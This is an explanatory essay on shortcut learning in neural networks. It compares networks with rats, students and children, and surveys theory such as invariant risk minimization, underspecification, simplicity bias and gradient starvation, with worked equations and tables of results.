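Animals, like networks, use cues nobody intended. Clever Hans watched his questioner's posture, and the maze rats smelled the paint. It is harder to say whether people and animals choose different cues from networks, and if so, why.

### When one cue crowds out another

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock. He then paired the noise with a light before each shock. The light predicted the shock as reliably as the noise did, but when Kamin turned on the light alone, the rats showed hardly any fear. Rats trained only with the noise and light together did fear the light. This effect is called blocking. In a related effect, overshadowing, both cues are present from the start and the animal learns mostly about the more noticeable one.

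Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained both effects in 1972 with one equation. On each trial, the strength $V_i$ of cue $i$ changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how noticeable the cue is, $\beta$ is a learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the total strength that the shock can support. The sum covers all the cues present, so the bracket measures how surprising the shock is. If the noise already has strength 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the bracket is zero and the light gains nothing. If both cues start at zero and the noise is four times as noticeable, the noise ends at 0.8 and the light at 0.2. A very simple network that learns by reducing its errors follows nearly the same rule.

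In 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to produce blocking, so it may be less reliable than textbooks suggest. But where it occurs, it resembles shortcut learning, because ignoring the light doesn't hurt the rat's predictions until the light appears without the noise.

Students take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe two imaginary history students. Alice wants to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob has learned the chapter by rote. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, so Bob does better. Educational researchers call Bob's approach surface learning, and it tends to help on typical multiple-choice exams. As with networks, a shortcut can earn a high score, and the score doesn't show that a shortcut was used.

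A learner often has to guess which of several rules the teacher means. In the commentary *Visual Categorization*, Wang (2026) gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other, which fits both "bird versus fish" and "flies versus swims". Wang also reports that monkeys generalise many visual rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but fail on culturally defined ones, which makes them more like networks trained only on images than like people. People may therefore seem to generalise better partly because they know which categories other people use.

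### The same extra cue for people and networks

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks to sort the same new objects into five categories. Each object consisted of small coloured patches arranged in five bars. The shape formed by the bars indicated the object's category, and so did a second cue, such as a red bar that appeared in only one category. Groups of 25 people saw 300 training pictures for a second each and learned from feedback. The network was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet.

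Test pictures then separated the cues. Some combined the shape of one category with the extra cue of another, while others had only the shape or only the extra cue. In a second round of experiments, all the training pictures had the extra cue but only 80% had the shape, so shape was the less reliable cue. In a third, there was no consistent shape.

| Extra cue | People's choice, both cues equally good | People's choice, extra cue better | People's accuracy with no shape to learn |
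| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and location of one patch | Shape | Shape | 17% |
| Colour of one bar | Shape | Shape | 21% |
| Average size of the patches | Shape | Shape | 52% |
| Colour of the whole object | 12 used shape, 13 used colour | 7 used shape, 18 used colour | 99% |

For the first three extra cues, people who saw only that cue scored no better than the 20% expected from guessing, even when it had been more predictive than shape in training. The network favoured the extra cue from the start, and relied on it almost exclusively once it became more predictive than shape. The network also learned all four extra cues when there was no shape.

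People could see the cues they missed. In a pilot study, they could point to where a particular patch had been. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people which cue to use, showed each picture for three seconds and offered more money, but people still couldn't learn the patch or the bar. The researchers suspect the task demands too much memory, since a learner has to remember five bar colours and compare them across many pictures. This is plausible, and it means people avoid such shortcuts partly because they can't learn them.

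When the extra cue was the colour of the whole object, people mostly learned either colour or shape, although an ideal learner would have used both. This resembles overshadowing, except that different people picked different cues.

Adults have had a lifetime in which shape was useful, so the researchers also tried a ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures that raise shape bias. It used shape more than the ordinary network did, but still switched to the extra cue when that cue was better, even when the researchers let only the last of its 50 layers learn. This is good evidence that a preference for shape is less firmly fixed in such networks than in people. The comparison is uneven, though, because the network trained on 2,000 pictures until it stopped improving, and people might also have switched to some of the cues after much more practice.

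All of these cues predicted the correct label in the training data. The network was the better learner by the usual standard of accuracy. People look wiser only because an object's shape usually matters more than a patch on it outside the laboratory.

### How children come to prefer shape

A two-year-old who hears a new object called a "dax" will tend to use the word for other solid objects of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture, as *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes. Psychologists also call this a shape bias, but it concerns how children name new objects, not how they recognise familiar ones in a cue-conflict test. The preference grows stronger with age, according to *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and its development in toddlers predicts when their vocabulary starts to grow faster.

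The shape bias seems to come partly from experience. Malhotra and colleagues cite studies in which intensive teaching of new categories created a shape bias in very young children. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports that simple networks can also develop one from fairly few examples. Children's early vocabulary includes many nouns for things with a characteristic shape, so a child who notices this can use shape as a guide to the next noun. On this account, the preference is partly a learned correlation, but one that still holds in most places where the child will use it.

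### How much a child has seen

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, asked whether people recognise distorted pictures well simply because they have seen so much. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They adapted the procedure of the original cue-conflict test, and the children pointed to icons on a sheet. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels turned black or white. Others had a smeared, wavy distortion.

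Children aged 4 to 6 made more mistakes than adults, but mostly on certain categories. For example, they recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. They were nearly as good as adults on cars and aeroplanes. Distortion reduced children's and adults' accuracy by about the same proportion. Children also outperformed networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, though networks trained on far larger datasets matched or beat adults.

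To estimate how much a child has seen, Huber and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and makes about 2.56 fixations a second:

$$99.41 \text{ million} \times 2.56 \approx 254 \text{ million fixations}.$$

Most fixations show nearly the same scene as the one before, so the researchers divided this number by 3 for a high estimate (about one new image a second) and by 24 for a low one.

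| Learner | Different images | Images including repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year-old | 11 to 85 million (estimated) | up to 254 million |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

SWAG needed roughly nine times as many images as the teenagers in the study to become about as robust, if each of their fixations (at most 779 million) counts as one image. People's advantage over BiT-M is less clear. BiT-M was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old after training on 14 million different pictures, which is within the range for a child. It was trained on each picture 30 times, but toddlers also see the same few cups and chairs repeatedly. Whether children need less data therefore depends partly on whether repeated views count as separate images. The test also favoured people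 because it used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies.

These results count against a simple version of the data-dependence explanation, in which robustness requires an enormous number of examples. They don't refute the weaker version, since more data did make networks robust to distortion. But robustness to noise is not a test of shortcuts, because noise doesn't suggest a particular wrong answer. The cue-conflict pictures are closer to such a test, and on those the gap between people and networks remained. Shape bias was 88% in the youngest children and 97% in adults, but at most 57% in the five networks, including those trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Children also tended to fail on the same distorted pictures as adults, while networks tended to fail on different ones.

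### Evolution and exploration

Counting the 254 million fixations a five-year-old has made doesn't account for abilities the child was born with. Animals that recognise food or predators in fog and darkness survive more often, so evolution could have favoured visual systems that learn robustly from little data. Huber and colleagues consider this likely, but they couldn't test children younger than four, so their experiment can't separate inherited abilities from early learning.

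A child's data also differs in kind. When a toddler turns a cup around, its outline and shading change continuously, but it remains the same cup. The child can also feel its shape. This is a small intervention in Pearl's sense, because the child causes the change and sees what stays the same. A collection of unrelated photographs doesn't allow this. Huber and colleagues mention a network that learned from touch as well as vision and became less sensitive to viewpoint. They also suggest that people may create extra training data by imagining and dreaming, which the count of fixations would not include.

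All this fits the correlational explanation but is not strong evidence for it, because no experiment here gave a network a child's experience while keeping everything else the same. Earlier attempts to train networks on video from head-mounted cameras had mixed results, and one study that Huber and colleagues cite estimated that networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people.

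### Whether the comparison is fair

A network's odd answer may reflect how it was tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They know something about falling but lack the motor control to show it when they handle toys.

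When comparing people and machines, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. One study passed pictures through a model of the human retina before feeding them to networks, then searched for small changes that still caused errors. Changes that made these networks label a cat "dog" also made the cat look doglike to people who saw the picture briefly. Another study used patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network labels "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. The network has to choose from a fixed list, and when people had to choose from such labels, they picked the same one as the network more often than chance would predict.

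Some differences remain after these checks. Nine convolutional networks did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone regarded this as a real gap. But researchers can misread such failures too. Earlier researchers had thought that visual reasoning tasks required feedback connections, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that they might not. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. Malhotra's participants, for example, couldn't learn a cue even after someone had pointed it out.

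Another way around the problem is to compare the parts of a picture that people and networks use, rather than their answers. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, asked people to mark the parts of pictures that mattered for recognising an object, and compared these with the parts that most influenced hundreds of networks. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then fell sharply among the most accurate networks. The match between networks and recordings from monkeys' brains followed a similar pattern. Maps of what a network uses are only indirect evidence, but a limited list of answers does not easily explain this decline.

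Firestone's distinction also applies to shortcuts, since a network that answers by texture may still contain information about shape. The distinction matters a lot to someone who wants to understand or retrain the network, but less to a hospital, which has to work with the network's answers.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The comparison with people also assumes that people use the right features. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors in a network, seemed to support this assumption. In the best-known one, an invisible change to a picture of a panda makes a network label it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers took such errors for a kind of overfitting.

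Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the network is responding to real patterns. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an opponent makes the worst small change $\delta$ to each picture $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0 \;\text{ (useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \;\text{ (robust)}.$$

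A feature can be useful without being robust. To show that networks learn such features, researchers altered each training picture imperceptibly until a trained network gave it a different label, then recorded that label as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

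| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned from what people can see would call real dogs cats and be wrong nearly every time. The network could score 43.7% only by using the invisible patterns, so those patterns must also predict the true class in ordinary pictures.

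This doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some use no such features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as bugs in a particular network. The useful patterns also seem to be of more than one kind. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates patterns connected to meaningful features from artifacts of the dataset.

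Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether the patterns that networks use but people can't see are knowledge that people lack or artifacts. An artifact can be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light is, even though the camera produced the flare. But some patterns that people can't see are real, such as plumage markings in colours that only birds can see, so being invisible to people doesn't make a pattern an artifact. Buckner suggests checking whether different kinds of network find the same pattern, and whether changing it changes anything else in the world. The second check is better, because networks trained on the same flawed pictures could all learn the same flaw.

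For people who rely on a network, where a pattern holds matters more than where it came from. Ilyas and colleagues tested on pictures from the same collections, so their results show that the invisible patterns work in-distribution, as do grass and hospital markers. If a pattern comes from the camera, a rule based on it fails when the user buys a new camera, even though the pattern was real. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust and interpretable models will need human assumptions built into their training.

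The same standard can favour the network. Buckner gives the example of protein folding, where networks predict the shapes of molecules better than older methods that people could understand, perhaps by using patterns too complex for people to grasp. If those patterns hold for the new proteins a biologist wants to study, the biologist has no reason to call them shortcuts.

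## Theory of why networks learn the easier cue

More than one rule can fit a network's training data. Theorists use datasets simple enough to analyse on paper to try to work out which rule a network will learn. Their results are relevant to all three explanations of brittleness.

### Cues that never disagree

In the stars-and-moons task, position and shape gave the same answer for every training picture, so more pictures of the same kind would not have separated the two rules. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several rules equally well. In such cases, a network's inductive bias determines which rule it learns.

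Data can break the tie if the link between cow and grass varies from place to place. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine one country where 80% of the cows stand on grass and another where 90% do. Developers usually shuffle such pictures together, which destroys the information about where the link is stronger. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the sources apart, call each one an environment, and look for a rule that is the best available in all of them at once:

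$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every environment } e.$$

Here $\Phi$ turns a picture into features, $w$ turns the features into an answer, and $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The first part minimizes the total error. The constraint requires that no other $w$ does better with the same features in any environment. Grass fails this requirement because the best classifier for the 90% country gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the 80% country, so $\Phi$ has to leave grass out.

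Their worked example has three variables, which we illustrate with an invented river: rainfall $X_1$, the river's level $Y$, and the number of flood warnings $X_2$. Each is measured as a departure from its average. Rainfall has variance $\sigma^2$, the river level is rainfall plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the number of warnings is the river level plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The table shows the weights that best predict the river level.

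| Predictors | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rainfall only | 1 | 1 |
| Warnings only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Rainfall and warnings | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the first rule has the same weight in both places. It is also the causal rule, since rain raises rivers and warnings don't. If an official stops issuing warnings, the other two rules fail. But the causal rule does much worse in ordinary testing. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, its average squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both predictors, so a developer who chose by test score would choose the wrong rule.

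The objective is hard to optimise directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. For each environment, the penalty measures whether multiplying the model's output by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If the model is already the best available in every environment, no such change would reduce its error.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that a rule found by its method carries over to new environments, but only for linear models trained on enough sufficiently different environments. For $d$ input numbers and a representation that keeps $r$ independent features, the theorem needs about $d - r + d/r$ environments. With 1,000 inputs and 500 features, that is about 502 environments. The paper reports a failed attempt to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models. Two environments were often enough in the paper's own experiments,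 but the method has a mixed record in later tests.

This argument requires a record of where each picture came from, but no experiment on cows. It also requires the correlation between the misleading cue and the label to vary between places. A chest tube would pass the test despite being a misleading cue, because it accompanies a collapsed lung nearly everywhere.

### Models that tie in testing

In the river example, the wrong rule scores better on the ordinary test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another kind of failure, in which competing rules score equally well and accidents of training determine which one the network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on an in-distribution test but might behave differently elsewhere.

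D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as an example. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a day. Values of $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fit this perfectly, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. In the standard model of epidemics, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and at less than 5% with the second. (These figures are invented, but D'Amour and colleagues found even larger differences.) A program that fits the early cases will return one pair or the other depending on where its search started.

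They looked for the same problem in image recognition by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on about 300 million pictures. The tests included pictures that were heavily pixelated or had altered contrast, and ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

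| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Runs with nearly identical ImageNet scores differed by several points on pixelated pictures, and a developer could not have used those scores to tell which run would do best. But accuracy on pixelated pictures fell by about 56 points in all the runs, and varied by only two or three points between seeds. Random variation in training therefore explains only a small part of these failures. The rest must come from something the runs shared, such as the data, the design or the training method, or from the pictures being harder.

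The seed mattered more for a shortcut based on gender. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored similarly on the ordinary test. They then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. The training task did not determine how much a model should use the stereotype, so its use varied from run to run.

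### A large cue and a reliable cue

A small example shows how a learning algorithm can favour a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the label better. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The intended feature always equals the label. The shortcut is $+3$ or $-3$, and its sign matches the label's in 95% of cases.

Logistic regression, the simplest relative of a neural network, gives each example the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers with the sign of the score. Training starts with both weights at zero and reduces the loss $\log(1 + e^{-y \cdot \text{score}})$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. At the start every example has equal influence, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of feature times label:

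$$w_1 \propto 1, \qquad w_2 \propto 0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 3 = 2.7.$$

Now take an example with label $+1$ whose shortcut is $-3$. Up to a constant factor, its score is

$$1 \times 1 + 2.7 \times (-3) = 1 - 8.1 = -7.1,$$

so the model gets it wrong. After one step the model is right on exactly the 95% of cases where the shortcut works, although a perfect feature was available. The cause is the shortcut's size. If the shortcut were $+1$ or $-1$ and still agreed with the label in 95% of cases, the weights would be in the ratio 1 to 0.9 and the conflicting example would score $1 - 0.9 = +0.1$, which is correct.

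Further training repairs the mistake. The maximum-margin classifier is the one that separates the two classes with the widest gap. To find it, we look for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which ignore the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier proofs that gradient descent on linear models tends towards the maximum-margin solution whenever a linear rule can separate the classes.

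But this convergence can be slow. With a step size of 1, the model misclassifies the conflicting examples for 22 steps and gets them right at the 23rd, so a developer who stopped training after ten steps would have a model that fails on all of them. Smaller steps take longer. The weight on the shortcut never returns to zero. It settles at $w_2 = \tfrac{1}{6}\log 19 \approx 0.49$, where the gradients from the agreeing and conflicting examples cancel, while $w_1$ keeps growing slowly without limit. The model stops depending on the shortcut only because the intended feature eventually outweighs it.

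The repair also depends entirely on the 5% of examples that conflict. If the shortcut always agreed with the label, only the first condition would remain, and the maximum-margin weights would be in the ratio 1 to 3. A conflicting example would then score $1 - 9 = -8$, no matter how long training lasted.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can fail in more ways than logistic regression. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one cut, with positive examples on one side and negative on the other. In what they call a 5-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four cuts.

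One dataset had 50 features, one linear and the other 49 complex (5-slab). To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once did not change the networks' answers and hardly affected their confidence. The same happened with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the complex ones.

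The researchers got the same result with pictures. They placed a handwritten 0 above photographs of cars and a handwritten 1 above photographs of trucks. Four well-known image networks used only the digit to classify the images. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature was right about 95% of the time, while every one of the complex 7-slab features was perfect. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. The logistic regression above could fit the exceptions only by learning the intended feature, but a large network can fit them one by one without changing its rule.

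Shah and colleagues also proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many features of pure noise, the weights on the linear feature become large, while those on the 3-slab feature barely change from their random starting values. In their experiments, combining several separately trained networks didn't remove the reliance on the simple feature, because all of them had learned the same one.

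Bands that alternate along a line are an odd kind of complexity, and nobody has shown that the outline of a cow has this banded structure while grass can be separated by a linear boundary. Shah and colleagues say they only hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this line of work used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature.

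### Gradient starvation

One explanation for why a network stops at the first good feature when others are available is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features "starve" rarer ones of the gradient they need. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed this into a general theory.

The two-feature example shows the mechanism. In logistic regression, and in networks trained with the same loss, an example's influence on the next step is $1/(1 + e^{m})$, where $m$ is its score on the correct side. At the start, $m = 0$ and every example's influence is 0.5. After one step of size 1, an agreeing example has $m = 4.55$ and its influence has dropped to about 0.01. The model already classifies it correctly, so it barely changes the weights, even though it contains a perfect copy of the intended feature. The conflicting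 examples are only 5% of the data but now supply about five-sixths of the push towards the intended feature.

This closely resembles blocking in rats, because a learner driven by its errors stops learning once it no longer makes them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all kinds of learning systems, and this would be one reason why.

*Gradient Starvation* defines the effect precisely. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be how strongly the finished network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

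$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

which means that strengthening one feature leaves the network with a weaker response to the other. The main theorem proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and the same examples contain both. It assumes a task with two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network could learn chess from the book, or it could learn to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, it makes no mistakes, so nothing pushes it to learn chess. In their view, the harm comes from failing to learn chess as well, not from learning to follow the arrows.

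One remedy the theory suggests is to penalise a network for very large scores, so that easy examples keep some influence. The researchers tried this on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label in training but mostly indicated the wrong label in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks had 9.4% accuracy. Both had therefore learned the colour, but the network trained with the penalty had also learned the digits' shapes.

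This supports the mechanism, with two reservations. First, the researchers used test results to choose the strength of the penalty, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do. Second, colour predicted the training labels correctly 85% of the time on average, while shape did so only 75% of the time because the dataset's makers had deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels. A network that relied on colour therefore did so partly because colour was the better predictor.

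Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature still works in deployment, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from fitting noise. The tendency that makes a network follow arrows may also partly explain why networks generalise at all.

### Predictivity and availability

The 23.7% on coloured digits mixes two causes, because colour was both the easier cue and the more reliable one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate them. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made artificial data from two features, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core (intended) feature, and hid both in a list of 100 numbers:

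$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c.$$

Both $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, so the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ controls how prominent the shortcut is without changing how well it predicts.

Some reliance on the shortcut can be correct here, because both features are imperfect and each adds some information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more each network relies on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier does, and they call this excess the shortcut bias. It can range from $-1$ to $1$, with 0 for a network that relies on the two features as the optimal classifier does.

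When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more prominent one. They also favoured a less predictive shortcut if it was prominent enough. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear models and larger in networks with a nonlinear step between layers.

Linear models probably show little bias because their early preference for the larger cue fades with training. In the two-feature example, the linear model relied on the larger cue at first, but this preference faded from the 23rd step on. More of the preference remains in nonlinear networks.

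In a version with pictures, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours each gave a clue to the label. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, and this preference grew with the difference in size. When the circle was four times as prominent, the network favoured it even if its colour was the less reliable clue. This could explain why networks that classify animals use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. Size doesn't explain every known shortcut. The metal markers on chest X-rays are tiny, but they are bright and look nearly the same in every image from a given hospital, which may make them available in another way.

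Hermann and colleagues supported these findings with a theory of very wide networks. When such a network trains on one picture, its answers to other pictures change too, by amounts that depend on a fixed measure of similarity called the neural tangent kernel. This kernel can be split into independent patterns, or eigenfunctions, that the network learns at different speeds. Hermann and colleagues proved that networks with ReLU units (the most common nonlinear step) are biased towards available features, while linear networks are not. The proof covers two-layer networks and uses several approximations. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the approach to realistic datasets and measures how closely a label lines up with the patterns that a network learns fastest.

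### A theorem about a harder feature

Most of these proofs treat the network as nearly linear in its weights, which leaves out much of what makes deep learning work. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid that assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* and follow a two-layer network through ordinary training from start to finish.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they match, so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

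Training goes through three stages. In the first, which is very short, every unit in the network aligns with the shortcut. In the second, the response to the shortcut grows exponentially, and the response to XOR grows at a similar rate but from a much smaller start. In the third and longest, the network classifies most examples confidently, so they lose their influence on training and the response to XOR hardly grows. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and zero on examples where it is wrong, as $d$ grows. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR.

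The theorem assumes that the network trains on new examples at every step, with large batches and small starting weights, and that there is one intended feature and one shortcut. The most important assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, so the theorem does not cover a fixed share such as 5%. It also describes the network after a set amount of training and doesn't prove that XOR would stay unlearned forever.

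For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit. In the simulations, networks with enough exceptions did eventually learn XOR. They kept the shortcut as well, with some units responding to one and some to the other. In the calculation, the squared response to the shortcut levels off at $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, and the response to XOR, starting from a small value $u_0$, overtakes it after a time

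$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/u_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}.$$

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For $u_0 = 0.001$, the formula gives these values:

| Share of exceptions | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 16 |
| 5% | 27 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

With 5% exceptions, $\gamma^*$ is $\log 19$, the same quantity that set the shortcut's weight in the two-feature example. In both models, the exceptions determine whether and when the intended feature outweighs the shortcut, and when they are rare, training may well end before that happens. This is a mathematical reason to balance datasets, since balancing raises the share of exceptions. The dataset-design explanation also supports balancing, for simpler reasons.

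### Weak correlations in very large datasets

In the two-feature example, a dataset a thousand times larger from the same source would not change the first step of gradient descent, because that step depends on averages over the data, which would be the same. By this reasoning, more data of the same kind doesn't weaken the initial pull of a shortcut. It does add more exceptions to the shortcut, and a larger number of exceptions is harder for a network to memorise.

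Large datasets also contain more cues that are too consistent to be chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues made the boldest version of this argument in *Competency Problems* (2021). They hold that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label, because other words can always change what it contributes. "Amazing" suggests a good film, but "amazing that anyone paid for this" does not. So for every word $x_i$ and every label $y$, an ideal dataset would satisfy

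$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}},$$

and any departure from this is suspect.

The usual check for a departure is a $z$-score, which measures how far an observed share is from the expected one in units of the variation that chance would produce. Suppose there are two labels and a word goes with one of them 52% of the time. If $n$ examples contain the word, then

$$z = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}} = 0.04\sqrt{n}.$$

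With 100 examples, $z$ is 0.4 and the excess could easily be luck, but with 100,000, $z$ is about 12.6 and luck can't explain it. Human writers' habits will leave nearly every word at least slightly unbalanced, so a large enough dataset will fail the check on nearly every common word.

A high $z$-score doesn't make a cue useful, however. In SNLI, 88% of the 108 hypotheses containing "sleeping" were labeled contradiction, compared with the one-third expected by chance. That gives a $z$ of about 12, nearly the same as for the 52% word. A model that relied on "sleeping" would be right 88% of the time on those sentences, while one that relied on the other word would be right only 52% of the time. The larger dataset also contains 48,000 counterexamples to the 52% rule. The argument shows that making a dataset larger won't remove its correlations, but not that networks trained on large datasets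 depend on them more.

Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) that correlation with the label is the wrong thing to check. The paper uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even though changing the word would never change the label. A director's name could be an example, if that director's films usually get good reviews. The paper also shows that a word can be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would change the label. For example, suppose a set of reviews say "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" equally often. Half of the reviews with "not" are positive, so "not" passes Gardner's check, yet adding or removing it always reverses the meaning.

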